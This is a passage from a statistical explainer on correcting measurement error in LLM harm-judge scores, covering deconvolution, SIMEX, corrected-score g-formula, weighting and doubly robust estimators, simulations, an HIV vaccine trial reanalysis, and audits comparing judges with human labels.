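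When the errors are normal, no function of the score W has an expected value of exactly 0 when the severity H is below c and exactly 1 when H is above c. A small change in H shifts the distribution of W only slightly, so the expected value of any function of W changes smoothly with H and cannot jump at c.

The developer must instead estimate the whole distribution of H from the distribution of W, which statisticians call deconvolution. The standard approach, which *Deconvolution of distribution functions without integral transforms* (2025) summarizes, uses characteristic functions. The characteristic function of W is φ_W(t) = E[exp(itW)], and it carries the same information as the distribution. For independent additive error,

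φ_W(t) = φ_H(t)φ_e(t).

The developer estimates φ_W from the judge scores, divides it by φ_e, and converts the result back into a distribution. Dattner and Reiser (2010), in *Estimation of distribution functions in measurement error models*, assume that the error distribution is known and that φ_e is never zero. A corrected linear regression needs only the variance of the error.

Dividing by φ_e(t) magnifies sampling noise. For normal errors, φ_e(t) = exp(−σ²t²/2), which is about 0.002 at t = 5 when σ² = 0.5. With 1,000 outputs, the sampling noise in φ_W is around 0.03, so dividing by 0.002 produces noise of about 16 in a quantity that cannot exceed 1. Deconvolution methods therefore damp the high values of t, which biases the estimate. The achievable precision depends heavily on the error distribution. *On deconvolution of distribution functions* (2010) derives the best possible rates for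 errors whose characteristic function falls more slowly than the normal one. With normal errors and few assumptions about H, the estimate may improve only with the logarithm of the sample size.

Assuming a shape for the distribution of severity makes the problem much easier. In the earlier example with a cut-off of 1, a developer who knew that severity was normal could subtract the error variance of 0.5 from the scores' variance of 1.5 and recover the true harm rate of 15.9%. Real severities are unlikely to be normal, because many outputs are plain refusals, which create a jump in the distribution at the bottom of the scale. *Estimation of distribution functions, their jumps and interval probabilities under measurement error* (2026) addresses such jumps.

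### Regression calibration and simulation extrapolation

Regression calibration corrects the data without changing the estimating function. The researcher predicts each output's true severity from its judge score and the prompt features, then runs the ordinary analysis on the predictions. Rosner and colleagues introduced the method to epidemiologists, according to *Regression analysis with categorized regression calibrated exposure*. With normal severities centred on zero and a reliability of 0.67, a judge score of 3 becomes a prediction of 2. In linear regression the method is equivalent to correcting for attenuation, as Carroll and Ruppert (2002) note, and it gives 0.50 in the example with 100 outputs. It can work without a calibration set if the researcher assumes an error variance, which *Sensitivity analysis for random measurement error using regression calibration and simulation-extrapolation*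 recommends varying as a check on the results. Unlike a corrected score, regression calibration requires a model of H given W. It is generally only approximate in curved models, because the square of a predicted severity is smaller on average than the square of the true one.

Simulation extrapolation, or SIMEX, estimates the effect of judge error by adding more error to the scores (Stefanski and Cook, 1993, *Simulation-Extrapolation*). The researcher adds random noise with variance kσ² to the scores, recalculates the naive estimate, and averages the result over many sets of noise. After repeating this for several values of k between 0 and 2, the researcher fits a curve to the averages and extends it back to k = −1, where the total error variance, (1 + k)σ², would be zero. In the example with 100 outputs, the slope is roughly 50/(150 + 50k), which gives 0.33, 0.25 and 0.20 at k = 0, 1 and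 2. A quadratic curve through these points reaches 0.45 at k = −1, short of the correct 0.50. Stefanski and Cook found that quadratic curves tend to undercorrect, though they considered a little undercorrection desirable because it reduces the estimate's variance.

SIMEX is closely related to the imaginary-error method. It adds noise √k V, where V is normal with variance σ², and at k = −1 this noise becomes iV. Novick and Stefanski's method calculates the estimating function directly at k = −1, which SIMEX can reach only by extrapolation. SIMEX is easier to apply because it needs only the software for the naive analysis, but its answer depends on choosing the right extrapolation curve.

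## The g-formula, weighting and doubly robust versions

The corrected regressions so far handle judge error but not confounding, and logged conversations usually have both. Richardson and colleagues therefore combine corrected scores with three standard adjustments for confounding: the g-formula, inverse probability weighting and doubly robust estimation. Each has an estimating function that works when true harmfulness H is known, and the imaginary-error method turns it into a function of the judge score W. The combined methods need neither repeated scores nor a calibration set if the researcher has a value for the error variance from another source.

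### The target and the assumptions

The target is the dose-response curve

η(h) = E[Y(h)],

which is the mean of the outcome Y if every reply had harmfulness h. It averages over all prompts, whereas a coefficient in an adjusted regression compares replies to prompts with the same features.

As an example, let Y be the number of further messages a user sends. Half the prompts are risky (L = 1) and half are ordinary (L = 0). The severity of replies is normal with variance 1, and its mean is 2 for risky prompts and 1 for ordinary ones. The judge's errors have variance σ² = 0.5. People who send risky prompts are more persistent, and each unit of harm costs three messages:

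E[Y | L, H] = 12.5 + 5L − 3H.

Since L averages 0.5, the true curve is η(h) = 15 − 3h.

All three methods rest on five assumptions, which Richardson and colleagues list. The first three are the standard conditions for adjusting for prompt features, and the last two concern the judge's error:

1. Causal consistency: Y = Y(h) when H = h. Two replies of equal severity must have the same average effect on users, even if one is a half-hearted refusal and the other a short, usable answer.
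2. Conditional exchangeability: Y(h) is independent of H given L. The features in L must also come before the reply, so the user's reaction to it cannot be one of them.
3. Positivity: the density f(h | l) is above zero for every kind of prompt l and every severity h under study. A request for a cake recipe will hardly ever draw a severely harmful reply, so a study of severe harm should leave such requests out.
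4. Classical additive error that is also normal.
5. A known error variance σ², or a way to estimate it.

They also assume that Y and L contain no measurement error. In the example, dealing with only one of the two problems gives a slope of −2 in a large sample, whichever problem it is:

| | Not adjusting for L | Adjusting for L |
|---|---|---|
| Ignoring judge error | −1.43 | −2 |
| Correcting for judge error | −2 | −3 |

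### The g-formula

The g-formula predicts every user's outcome at a chosen level of harm and averages the predictions. It needs an outcome model μ(L, H; β) for the mean of Y given L and H. Without judge error, the estimating function has one part for β and one for the curve:

{Y − μ(L, H; β)} ∂μ(L, H; β)/∂β

η(h) − μ(L, h; β).

Only the part for β needs a correction. The part for the curve contains the number h, which the researcher chooses, and never the measured severity of a reply. The corrected part for β is

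E[Re({Y − μ(L, W + iV; β)} ∂μ(L, W + iV; β)/∂β) | Y, L, W],

where V is the simulated normal error with variance σ² and Re takes the real part. For the linear model β₀ + β_L L + β_H H, this works out to

(1, L, W)(Y − β₀ − β_L L − β_H W) + (0, 0, β_H σ²),

which is ordinary least squares with one added term. The computation has four steps:

1. Choose the outcome model and obtain σ².
2. Solve the corrected equations for β.
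3. Set the harmfulness of every reply to h, predict Y from the model and each prompt's own features, and average the predictions.
4. Repeat step 3 for a grid of values of h.

If every reply had severity 3, users would send 6 further messages on average. The uncorrected g-formula gives 7.5, because its curve is 13.5 − 2h.

The averaging in step 3 matters more when the effect of harm depends on the prompt. Suppose a unit of harm reduced the number of messages by two after an ordinary prompt and by four after a risky one. The curve would have a slope of −3 in this traffic, where half the prompts are risky, but −2.4 in traffic where only 20% are.

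The proof that the method works is short. If the outcome model is correct, Y − μ(L, H; β) averages zero at every L and H, so the part for β is unbiased. For the curve,

E[Y(h)] = E{E[Y(h) | L]} = E{E[Y(h) | L, H = h]} = E{E[Y | L, H = h]} = E[μ(L, h; β)].

The second equality uses exchangeability, the third uses consistency, and the last uses the outcome model. The corrected function has the same expected value as the error-free one, so it is unbiased too.

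The estimate therefore depends on the outcome model. If users' persistence rises steeply with risk and the model fits a straight line, the estimate can be wrong even with a perfect judge. The g-formula still needs no assumption about the distribution of true severity, an advantage of corrected scores that *Measurement errors in control risk regression* also describes.

### Weighting

Inverse probability weighting replaces the outcome model with a model of how harmful the replies to each kind of prompt are. The researcher also specifies a marginal structural model, which is a formula for the curve, such as η(h; γ) = γ₀ + γ₁h. It leaves out prompt features because the weights adjust for confounding.

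Each reply gets the stabilised weight

SW(L, H) = f(H)/f(H | L),

where f(H) is the density of severity over all replies and f(H | L) is its density among replies to prompts with features L. A yes-or-no exposure would have probabilities here. A continuous one needs densities, because the probability of any exact severity is zero.

In the example, a reply with a severity of 3 has a weight of 2.7 if the prompt was ordinary and 0.6 if it was risky, assuming normal densities. About 82% of replies at this severity answered risky prompts, so before weighting they mostly come from persistent users. After weighting, the two kinds of prompt count equally (0.18 × 2.7 ≈ 0.82 × 0.6), as they do in the traffic as a whole. This holds at every severity, so the weighted data show no link between harmfulness and prompt risk.

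Without judge error, the estimating function for γ is

SW(L, H){Y − η(H; γ)} ∂η(H; γ)/∂γ,

with further equations for the parameters of the weights. Chen (2024), in *A note on marginal structural models with continuous treatment*, gives a short proof that this function is unbiased. By Bayes' rule, f(l | h)/f(h | l) = f(l)/f(h), so dividing by f(h | l) replaces the mix of prompts found at severity h with the mix found overall. Hence

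E[SW(L, H) Y | H = h] = ∫ E[Y | L = l, H = h] f(l) dl = η(h).

The weights themselves average 1 at each severity, so the weighted residual Y − η(h; γ) averages zero.

This argument requires a correct f(H | L), but the numerator f(H) can be wrong. A wrong numerator multiplies the average at severity h by a constant, so an average of zero stays zero. The numerator is included to keep the weights from becoming extreme. *A Doubly Robust Approach to Evaluating the Impact of Hospital Length of Stay*, which applies such weights to days in hospital, also requires a correct density model for the weights to be valid.

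The researcher never sees H, so the densities have to come from W. When severity is normal given L, this takes three steps:

1. Regress W on L by ordinary least squares. The fitted values estimate the mean severity m for each kind of prompt.
2. Subtract σ² from the residual variance to get δ², the variance of severity given L. In the example this is 1.5 − 0.5 = 1.
3. Take the overall mean of W as the mean severity μ, and subtract σ² from its overall variance to get τ². In the example this is 1.75 − 0.5 = 1.25.

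For other densities, Richardson and colleagues suggest regression calibration or SIMEX.

Fitting the densities correctly is only half the job, because the weight still has to be evaluated at an unknown H. The corrected estimating function for γ is

E[Re(SW(L, W + iV){Y − η(W + iV; γ)} ∂η(W + iV; γ)/∂γ) | Y, L, W].

The correction has to apply to the product of the weight and the regression. Correcting each separately and then multiplying them would not give the right expected value, because both contain the same judge error.

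A computer can average over draws of V, as before. With normal densities and a straight-line curve there is also a closed form. The version printed in Richardson and colleagues' appendix has sign errors, so it is worth deriving again. The error-free weight has the form

SW(L, H) = s exp{b(H − c)²},

with b = (1/δ² − 1/τ²)/2, c = (m/δ² − μ/τ²)/(2b) and s = (δ/τ) exp{−(m − μ)²/(2(τ² − δ²))}. Let k = 1/(1 + 2bσ²). The corrected weight is

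SW_c = s√k exp{kb(W − c)²},

and the corrected equations use the shrunken score W̃ = c + k(W − c):

Σ SW_c (Y − γ₀ − γ₁W̃) = 0

Σ SW_c {W̃(Y − γ₀ − γ₁W̃) + γ₁kσ²} = 0.

This is a weighted version of the corrected linear regression, with a slightly smaller error variance, kσ². In the example, k is 0.91, and a judge score of 3 gets a weight of 2.2 for an ordinary prompt and 0.57 for a risky one.

Large weights can still make the estimate unstable. With normal densities and no judge error, the weights have finite variance only if L explains less than half of the variance in severity. With judge error, the corrected weights have finite variance only if that share is below 1/(2 + σ²/δ²). In the example, the limit is 40% and L explains 20%. Rich prompt features make exchangeability more believable but can raise the share above the limit.

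A normal density also fits harm data badly when many replies are plain refusals. *Two-stage Estimation for Causal Inference Involving a Semi-continuous Exposure* (2025) first estimates the effect of the exposure level among exposed units, then compares one reference level with no exposure. But the method does not correct for measurement error, and a noisy judge makes it uncertain which replies count as unexposed. Adding a second normal component for refusals to f(H | L) would not solve the problem either. The sum of two normal densities is zero at some complex values of H, so the weight is no longer an entire function and the exact correction fails, as it does in logistic regression.

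### The doubly robust version

The doubly robust estimator puts the weights into the g-formula. Its estimating function has the equations for the weights, followed by

SW(L, H){Y − μ(L, H; β)} ∂μ(L, H; β)/∂β

η(h) − μ(L, h; β).

The imaginary-error correction again applies to the weighted equations for β. The researcher fits the densities from W, solves the corrected equations for β, and then, for each h, averages the predictions over all prompts.

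If the researcher leaves L out of the outcome model but uses correct weights, the weighted regression of Y on H alone is the weighting estimator, and its slope is still −3. If the weights leave out L, they all equal 1, and a correct outcome model recovers −3 by the ordinary g-formula. Leaving L out of both the weights and the outcome model gives −2.

If the outcome model is correct, Y − μ(L, H; β) averages zero at every L and H. Multiplying it by any function of L and H, including a wrong weight, leaves the average at zero. The rest of the proof is the same as for the g-formula.

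Suppose only the density f(H | L) is correct. Let β* be the value at which the corrected equations average zero, and let η*(h) = E[μ(L, h; β*)] be the curve it implies. Suppose also that the outcome model is linear.

1. The corrected function has the same average as the error-free one, so the error-free equations also average zero at β*. They include one equation for the intercept and one for H, so E[SW(L, H){Y − μ(L, H; β*)}(1, H)] = 0.
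2. Correct weights replace the mix of prompts at each severity with the overall mix. This turns Y into η(H) and μ(L, H; β*) into η*(H), so E[{η(H) − η*(H)}(1, H)] = 0.
3. If η and η* are both straight lines, their difference is a + dH for some numbers a and d. Adding a times the intercept equation to d times the equation for H gives E[(a + dH)²] = 0, so a and d are both zero and the curves are the same.

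Step 3 works only if the true curve has the shape that the outcome model implies. Correct weights compensate for a mistake about prompt features, but not for a mistake about how harm affects users. If each further unit of harm reduces the number of messages by less than the one before, a straight-line model gives the wrong curve even with perfect weights. Richardson and colleagues therefore recommend the estimator only when the researcher believes the outcome model is compatible with the true marginal curve.

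Chen identifies two kinds of outcome model whose average over prompts keeps the same form. A linear model averages to a line. A log-linear model without interactions between H and L averages to another log-linear curve, because

E[exp(β₀ + β_L L + β_H h)] = exp(β_H h) E[exp(β₀ + β_L L)].

Under the log link, step 3 needs a small change because the difference of two exponential curves is not a line. Multiplying that difference by the difference of the curves' exponents gives a product that is never negative, so an average of zero again means the curves are equal. Step 1 fails with Richardson and colleagues' general formula, which multiplies the residual by ∂μ/∂β. This derivative contains μ as an extra factor, so the equations for (1, H) no longer follow. The proof does work with a weighted version of the Poisson score, which lacks this factor.

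Logistic regression fails because an average of logistic curves is not logistic. Suppose the log-odds that a user leaves are h − 2 for half of users and h + 2 for the other half. One unit of harm adds exactly 1 to every user's log-odds. But the log-odds for the whole population are 0, 0.45, 1.05 and 1.83 at h = 0, 1, 2 and 3. These increases are all smaller than 1, and they grow with h. A logistic outcome model and a logistic marginal model therefore cannot both be correct when the outcome depends on both L and H. For a yes-or-no outcome, the researcher can use a linear or log link, though either can predict probabilities above 1.

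The three versions differ in what must be right beyond the five assumptions:

| Estimator | What must be correctly specified |
|---|---|
| G-formula | The outcome model |
| Weighting | The density of H given L, and the marginal model |
| Doubly robust | Either the outcome model, or the density of H given L together with the shape of the marginal curve |

*Misspecification of confounder-exposure and confounder-outcome associations leads to bias in effect estimates* makes a similar comparison for the ordinary estimators. The corrected estimators also depend on the error model, and double robustness does not protect against misspecifying it. If σ² is wrong, or if the error depends on L, both halves of the proof fail.

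### Standard errors and software

All three estimators set the average of an estimating function Ψ to zero, so the same formula gives their standard errors. The sandwich variance is

Var(θ̂) ≈ A⁻¹B(A⁻¹)ᵀ/n,

where A is minus the average derivative of Ψ with respect to θ, and B is the average of ΨΨᵀ. B measures how much the function varies from reply to reply, and A measures how quickly its average moves away from zero when θ is wrong. For a sample mean, A is 1 and B is the variance, which gives the familiar variance divided by n.

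For weighting and the doubly robust version, Ψ should include the equations for the weights so that the standard error reflects uncertainty in the weights. The sandwich formula tends to underestimate standard errors in small samples, and Richardson and colleagues point to a bias correction by Fay and Graubard.

Suppose the example has 1,000 replies and the number of messages has variance 4 given L and H. The corrected g-formula slope then has a standard error of about 0.12, so a typical 95% confidence interval runs from −3.24 to −2.76. Without the correction, the standard error is 0.07, but the interval runs from −2.13 to −1.87, well away from the true value. With perfect scores the standard error would be 0.06, so judge error roughly doubles the standard error of the corrected slope.

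Richardson and colleagues published the three methods in Biometrics (2025) and implemented them in the R package *mismex*, which is available on GitHub. The g-formula can use the closed forms for linear, Poisson and gamma regression, but the weighting and doubly robust versions cannot use them directly because the weights also contain the exposure.

### Finding the error variance

*Estimation of the average treatment effect with variable selection and measurement error*, which corrects for errors in confounders, lists three sources of information about the error variance: a validation sample with both true and measured values, an earlier study of the same variables, and repeated measurements. For a harm judge, the validation sample is a calibration set with human severity scores.

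If the judge scores reply i several times, kᵢ in all, the estimate is

σ̂² = Σᵢ Σⱼ (Wᵢⱼ − W̄ᵢ)² / Σᵢ (kᵢ − 1),

where Wᵢⱼ is the score from run j and W̄ᵢ is the mean score for reply i. For three replies with scores of 3 and 4, 6 and 6, and 2 and 4, the squared deviations add up to 2.5 and the denominator is 3, so σ̂² is 0.83. This is the error variance of a single run. A researcher who analyses the mean of k runs should divide it by k. Errors that a judge repeats on every run do not enter the estimate at all.

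An estimated variance brings uncertainty of its own. If the researcher adds the equation

Σⱼ (Wᵢⱼ − W̄ᵢ)² − (kᵢ − 1)σ² = 0

to the others, the sandwich formula takes that uncertainty into account.

When nothing is known about σ², Richardson and colleagues recommend a sensitivity analysis in which the researcher sets an upper bound and repeats the estimate for a range of values below it. In the example, the estimated slope is −3/(1.5 − σ²). It is −2 assuming no error, −2.4 for an error variance of 0.25, −3 for the correct 0.5, −4 for 0.75 and −6 for 1. The error variance also cannot exceed the variance of the judge scores given L, which can be estimated from the data and is 1.5 here. The researcher could conclude that harmful replies reduce the number of messages but could not say by how much. With several noisy exposures, the researcher has to vary a whole matrix of variances and covariances,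 and the results soon become hard to interpret.

### When the exposure is the safety intervention

A developer comparing model variants knows which variant produced each reply. The exposure is then T, which has zero error variance, so every draw of V is zero and T replaces W + iV. The three corrected estimators become the ordinary g-formula, weighting and doubly robust estimators.

If a coin flip assigns each prompt to a variant, P(T | L) = P(T), every stabilised weight is 1, and weighting gives the plain difference in means. If the developer instead randomly sends 80% of risky prompts and 50% of ordinary ones to the variant with the intervention, the weights differ but are known exactly. With equal numbers of risky and ordinary prompts, that variant handles 65% of the traffic, so its replies get a weight of 0.65/0.8 = 0.81 for risky prompts and 0.65/0.5 = 1.3 for ordinary ones. Richardson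 and colleagues note that when the weights are known, the researcher can drop the equations that estimate them.

The judge's error is now in the outcome, and none of the three estimators corrects it there, so a difference in harm rates based on yes-or-no verdicts stays biased.

The methods are useful when a researcher studies the intervention and harmfulness together, for example to learn whether a safer variant drives users away for reasons other than the severity of its replies. They allow several exposures, some measured without error, so T can have an error variance of zero and H an error variance of σ². Exchangeability must then hold for both. Studies with several exposures often multiply a separate weight for each, which assumes that the exposures are independent given L. Richardson and colleagues warn that this assumption is doubtful when one exposure affects another, and a safety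 intervention is meant to affect harmfulness. The weight's denominator should therefore be P(T | L) f(H | T, L), with a model of severity that includes the variant.

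## Simulations and a vaccine trial reanalysis

The proofs for the three corrected estimators apply to very large samples. To see how the estimators behave with a few hundred or a few thousand observations, Richardson and colleagues generated 1,000 data sets for each setting from known equations, added noise to the exposure, and compared the estimates with the true effect. They report bias (the average estimate minus the true value) and coverage (the share of 95% confidence intervals that contain the true value). Coverage should be 95%, give or take about 1.4 points because of chance.

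### A curved effect

The first simulation tests the corrected g-formula. The covariate L is uniform between 0 and 1, the true exposure H is normal with mean L and variance 0.25, and the outcome has mean

0.25H + 0.5H² − 0.5H³ + L.

The measurement W is the exposure plus normal error with variance 0.05, which gives a reliability of 0.87. Reliability falls to 0.80 for the square of the exposure and 0.75 for the cube.

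Richardson and colleagues compared five versions of the g-formula: an "oracle" that uses the true H, a naive version that treats W as H, regression calibration, SIMEX, and the corrected score. They estimated the dose-response curve from h = −1 to h = 2. The naive, regression calibration and SIMEX curves were all biased, and larger samples did not reduce the bias. The corrected score curve was close to the truth, with some bias near the ends that shrank as the sample grew. SIMEX might have done better with an extrapolation curve other than the quadratic they used.

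At h = 1, where the true mean outcome is 0.75, the naive and corrected versions compare as follows:

| Sample size | Naive bias | Naive coverage | Corrected bias | Corrected coverage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 400 | −0.029 | 74.4% | 0.017 | 89.8% |
| 800 | −0.029 | 59.9% | 0.009 | 90.1% |
| 8,000 | −0.028 | 1.0% | 0.002 | 93.2% |

Coverage of the naive intervals falls sharply because they narrow around the wrong value. The corrected intervals are slightly too narrow in small samples. Fay and Graubard's adjustment raised their coverage to between 95% and 98%, but at n = 400 it overestimated the standard error, which averaged 0.075 when the estimates had a standard deviation of 0.040.

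At n = 400, the naive estimate was typically a little closer to the truth than the corrected one, because the corrected estimate varied more and this outweighed the naive estimate's bias. The root-mean-square error, which combines bias and variance, was 0.038 for the naive estimate and 0.043 for the corrected one. At n = 800 the corrected estimate had the smaller error, 0.029 against 0.035, and at n = 8,000 its error was about a third of the naive estimate's.

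### Two noisy exposures

The second simulation tests corrected weighting with two exposures, H₁ and H₂. The covariate L is normal with mean zero. Given L, the exposures are normal with means L² and −L² and variance 1. The outcome has mean H₁ + H₂ + L, so the true slope for each exposure is 1. Each measurement has an error variance of 0.2 and a reliability of 0.84.

At n = 800, the naive slopes had biases of −0.169 and −0.168, and only 1.2% and 1.6% of their intervals contained the true value. Attenuation predicts this bias almost exactly. Among individuals with the same L, each exposure has variance 1 and its measurement has variance 1.2, so a slope of 1 shrinks to 1/1.2, or 0.83. The corrected slopes had biases of 0.001 and −0.001, and 95.5% and 94.5% of their intervals contained the true value. Regression calibration and SIMEX left substantial bias in the slopes.

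The corrected slopes had standard errors of 0.052 and 0.055, compared with 0.039 and 0.040 for the oracle. A researcher would need nearly twice as much data to match the oracle's precision, even though the measurements are fairly reliable.

This design had little confounding for the weights to remove. The exposures depend on L only through L², so individuals with L = 0.5 and L = −0.5 have the same distribution of exposures and are equally common. The effects of L on the outcome therefore cancel, and an unweighted regression on the true exposures would also give slopes of 1. The good results show that the correction removes noise from a weighted estimator, but they provide little evidence about whether the weights remove confounding.

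### Deliberately wrong models

The third simulation does include real confounding. L₁ is a coin flip and L₂ is normal. The exposure has mean 0.1 − 0.1L₁ + 0.3L₂ and variance 0.04, and the probability of a yes-or-no outcome is

0.35 + 0.15H + 0.25L₁ + 0.2L₂ + 0.05HL₁ + 0.1HL₂.

Averaged over the covariates, each unit of exposure raises this probability by 0.175. The error variance is 0.02 and the reliability 0.69. Richardson and colleagues misspecified the exposure model by leaving out L₁, and the outcome model by leaving out L₁ and its interaction with H. With 2,000 individuals, the bias of the estimated slope, with coverage in brackets, was:

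| Correct models | G-formula | Weighting | Doubly robust |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both | 0.000 (94.2%) | 0.001 (93.5%) | 0.002 (92.6%) |
| Exposure model only | −0.149 (39.7%) | 0.001 (93.5%) | −0.001 (93.3%) |
| Outcome model only | 0.000 (94.2%) | −0.147 (47.9%) | 0.001 (93.0%) |
| Neither | −0.149 (39.7%) | −0.147 (47.9%) | −0.147 (47.0%) |

The doubly robust estimator works if either model is correct. When both are wrong, all three estimators underestimate the effect by about 84% because they leave out L₁. L₁ raises the probability of the outcome by about 0.25 and has a covariance of −0.025 with the exposure, whose variance is 0.0425 after accounting for L₂. By the usual omitted-variable formula, leaving out L₁ biases the slope by about 0.25 × (−0.025)/0.0425 = −0.147.

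Richardson and colleagues acknowledge that doubly robust estimators can do worse than the others when both models are wrong. They did not do worse in this simulation, but it included only one kind of modeling mistake. It did not include an outcome model with the wrong shape for the effect of the exposure, which correct weights cannot fix.

The doubly robust estimator protects against a wrong model but is less precise than the g-formula when both models are correct. Its slope had a standard error of 0.085, compared with 0.068 for the g-formula slope, so it needs about 56% more data for the same precision. At n = 400 its standard error was 0.187, larger than the effect.

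A further run of the same design included a naive doubly robust estimator, which adjusts for confounding but ignores measurement error. Its bias was −0.058 and its coverage 76.6%. Omitting L₁ caused about two and a half times as much bias as ignoring the noise. At n = 2,000, the naive estimate was again slightly closer to the truth on average than the corrected one, because its standard error was only 0.049. Based on these figures, the corrected estimate would become the closer of the two at roughly 2,900 individuals. With smaller samples, the main reason to use the correction is to get confidence intervals with the correct coverage.

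### Stress tests

Richardson and colleagues reran the second simulation under less favourable conditions. They first lowered the reliability in steps from 1 to 0.5, with n = 800. The corrected slope stayed approximately unbiased and its coverage stayed near 95%, but its variance grew. At a reliability of 0.5, three of the 1,000 estimates were above 2, more than double the true value.

Some judges fall in this range. *The Coin Flip Judge?* (2026), a study of judges that rate response quality, had two older OpenAI models score the same responses 50 times. The reliability of a single score was 0.58 for GPT-4o-mini and 0.77 for GPT-4.1-mini. These figures reflect only variation between runs, so reliability measured against a human standard could be lower.

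The next test replaced the known error variance with an estimate from a pilot study that measured each person five times. The corrected slope remained approximately unbiased however small the pilot was, but small pilots made the confidence intervals too narrow. With normal errors, the estimated error variance is typically off by about 22% for a pilot of 10 people and about 7% for a pilot of 100.

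A pilot of repeated runs can underestimate a harm judge's error, and a larger pilot would not fix this. *Three Ways Classical Test Theory Can Mislead About LLM Judges* (2026) points out that repeating a judge with a fixed prompt measures only the randomness in its sampling and misses the effect of the prompt's wording. In an early pilot for that study, 20 responses received identical scores in two runs. From these scores, the formula for repeated measurements would give an error variance of zero, and the corrected score would equal the naive one. Yet in the main study, the judge's error rate on individual checklist items was 4.72%.

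The most damaging test was a near violation of positivity. Richardson and colleagues changed the mean exposures from L² and −L² to 4L² and −4L², which made some exposures extremely rare at some values of L. Even the oracle had biases of about 0.05 in each slope and coverage of about 72%. The corrected slopes had standard errors of 0.76 and 0.88, seven to nine times the oracle's. With 8,000 individuals, the standard errors were still 0.66 and 0.33. The naive slopes were biased by −0.13 and −0.21 but were usually much closer to the truth than the corrected slopes.

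Harm data could easily have this problem, because a model may refuse nearly every request about explosives and answer nearly every request about cooking. A researcher should therefore examine the weights before trying the correction.

The last test used multiplicative error, where W is H times a random factor with mean 1, so the error grows with the size of the exposure. The corrected estimator, which is designed for additive error, was biased at low reliabilities. It still had less bias and better coverage than the naive estimator at every reliability from 0.5 to 1.

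This is a fairly mild violation, because multiplicative error still averages zero at every true value. In an unweighted linear regression, the corrected score would remain consistent because it needs only the average error variance. The bias here comes from the weights, which depend on the exposure in a more complicated way. A judge that consistently scores severe outputs too low would violate the assumption more seriously.

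### The HVTN 505 reanalysis

Richardson and colleagues also applied the doubly robust estimator to HVTN 505, a trial of a preventive HIV vaccine in the United States. The trial's safety board stopped it after the first interim analysis because the vaccine neither prevented infection nor reduced the amount of virus, according to *Current approaches to HIV vaccine development*. Later work found that vaccine recipients with stronger responses on certain immune markers were less likely to become infected. If the markers themselves lower the risk, researchers could design future vaccines to raise them.

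The data resemble logs of harmful replies in that nobody assigned the marker levels at random, the laboratory measurements contain error, and the outcome is rare. The reanalysis examined two markers one at a time, both on a log scale. ADCP measures how well antibodies prompt immune cells to engulf their targets, and RII measures how well antibodies recruit a receptor on those cells. The models adjusted for age, race, body mass index, behavioural risk and two measures of T-cell response.

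The trial had marker measurements for every infected vaccine recipient but only a sample of the uninfected. Richardson and colleagues therefore gave each person an additional weight equal to one over their chance of selection. They tested this approach by simulation with 2,000 individuals. When the sample included only 5% of the uninfected, coverage for the corrected estimator was 88%. The oracle did no better, so the low coverage was due to the shortage of uninfected people. A researcher could use the same design to save money on an expensive judge by scoring every reply after which a user left and a random sample of the rest.

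No repeated measurements were available to estimate the error variance, so Richardson and colleagues assumed values of 0, 1/8, 3/16 and 1/4 of each marker's variance, which correspond to reliabilities from 1 down to 0.75. For both markers, higher levels were associated with a lower estimated risk of infection at every assumed error variance, and the confidence regions widened as the assumed error grew. Only 25 infected people had marker measurements, and Richardson and colleagues conclude that larger studies are needed for firmer results.

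The analysis has other weak points. They found two outliers that fitted the exposure model for RII poorly, and removing these widened the intervals at low marker levels. In a supplementary analysis with a quadratic effect, they considered error variances only up to 1/8 of the marker's variance, because larger values can make curved models unstable. If the two markers are biologically linked, changing one would also change the other, which makes the effect of each alone hard to interpret. The analysis also used a log link, for which the proof of double robustness has a gap, and every simulation of the doubly robust estimator used a linear model.

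The trial shows how to apply the analysis to real data, but it cannot confirm the corrected answer because nobody knows the markers' true effects.

### From simulated noise to harm judges

In all of these simulations, the error is unrelated to the covariates and the outcome among individuals with the same true exposure. None uses scores from a language model, and all come from the people who developed the estimators. A blinded comparison by other statisticians, *Methods for adjusting for covariate measurement error in flexible modelling* (2026), tested regression calibration, multiple imputation, SIMEX and Bayesian methods under classical error, but not corrected scores. According to the companion design paper of the same title, the organisers chose methods that were widely accepted, well researched and easy to program.

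Language models can make errors that depend on features of the text. *"You" Is Not Toxic* (Yue and Vance, 2026) compared automated toxicity labels with crowd labels on 1.25 million news comments. Claude Haiku 5.5 tended to mistake the word "you" for a sign of toxicity, and deeper replies in a thread use the word more often. Toxicity therefore appeared to rise by 0.93 percentage points with each level of reply depth, while the crowd labels showed a fall of 0.12 points. A textbook correction for the model's overall error rates raised the false increase to 2.02 points. That correction is for yes-or-no labels, but a corrected score has a similar weakness, because its single error variance does not show which texts the judge scores too high.

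A literature search up to December 2026 found no study that applies corrected scores to a harm judge. *Quantifying and Correcting Measurement Error in LLM-Generated Classifications* (2025) proposes a different correction for language model labels, based on a model of repeated judgments with correlated errors. The paper extends this model to treatment effects but leaves a simulation of that extension to future work.

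The closest application is in *What Makes a Good Response?*, which uses a judge's ratings of interview answers to predict how much each answer contributed to a study's findings, and checks the results with SIMEX. The researchers set the amount of added noise from the agreement between the judge and human raters, so the check covers more than variation between runs. The correction raised the coefficient for relevance to the research question from 0.92 to 1.32 and cut the coefficient for spontaneity from 0.093 to 0.002. Answers that score well on one quality often score well on others, so noise in one predictor can shift part of its effect onto another. Correcting for that noise can therefore lower some coefficients while raising others.

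GPT-5.4 rated both the predictors and the outcome in that study. If it overrates fluent answers on every scale, its errors in the predictors and the outcome are correlated. Neither SIMEX with independent noise nor a corrected score would remove the resulting bias. A study of harmful replies can avoid this problem by using an outcome that no judge has to rate, such as whether the user sends another message.

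## Judge errors measured against human labels

Researchers can check whether a harm judge's errors are classical by having people label the same outputs. They can then test whether the errors average zero and are unrelated to the output's true harmfulness, the prompt, the model that wrote the output and other judges' errors. Most audits report only overall agreement, so evidence on these points has to come from the audits that break down their results.

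### How often judges agree with people

The worst results come from *A Coin Flip for Safety*. The researchers attacked four open models, with between 1 and 32 billion parameters, using 100 harmful requests from HarmBench, a public collection. They compared the verdicts of four judges (Aegis-Guard, the HarmBench classifier, JailJudge and Llama Guard 3) with human labels on 2,746 outputs. Half the outputs for each pairing of model and attack were harmful, so guessing would score 50%. Three of the judges scored 51%, 54% and 59%. On a balanced set, accuracy is the average of sensitivity and specificity, so these scores correspond to a Youden's J of 0.02, 0.08 and 0.18.

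Moving the cut-off would not have helped much. On outputs from Llama-3.1-8B, JailJudge scored a random harmful output above a random harmless one between 48% and 64% of the time, depending on the attack.

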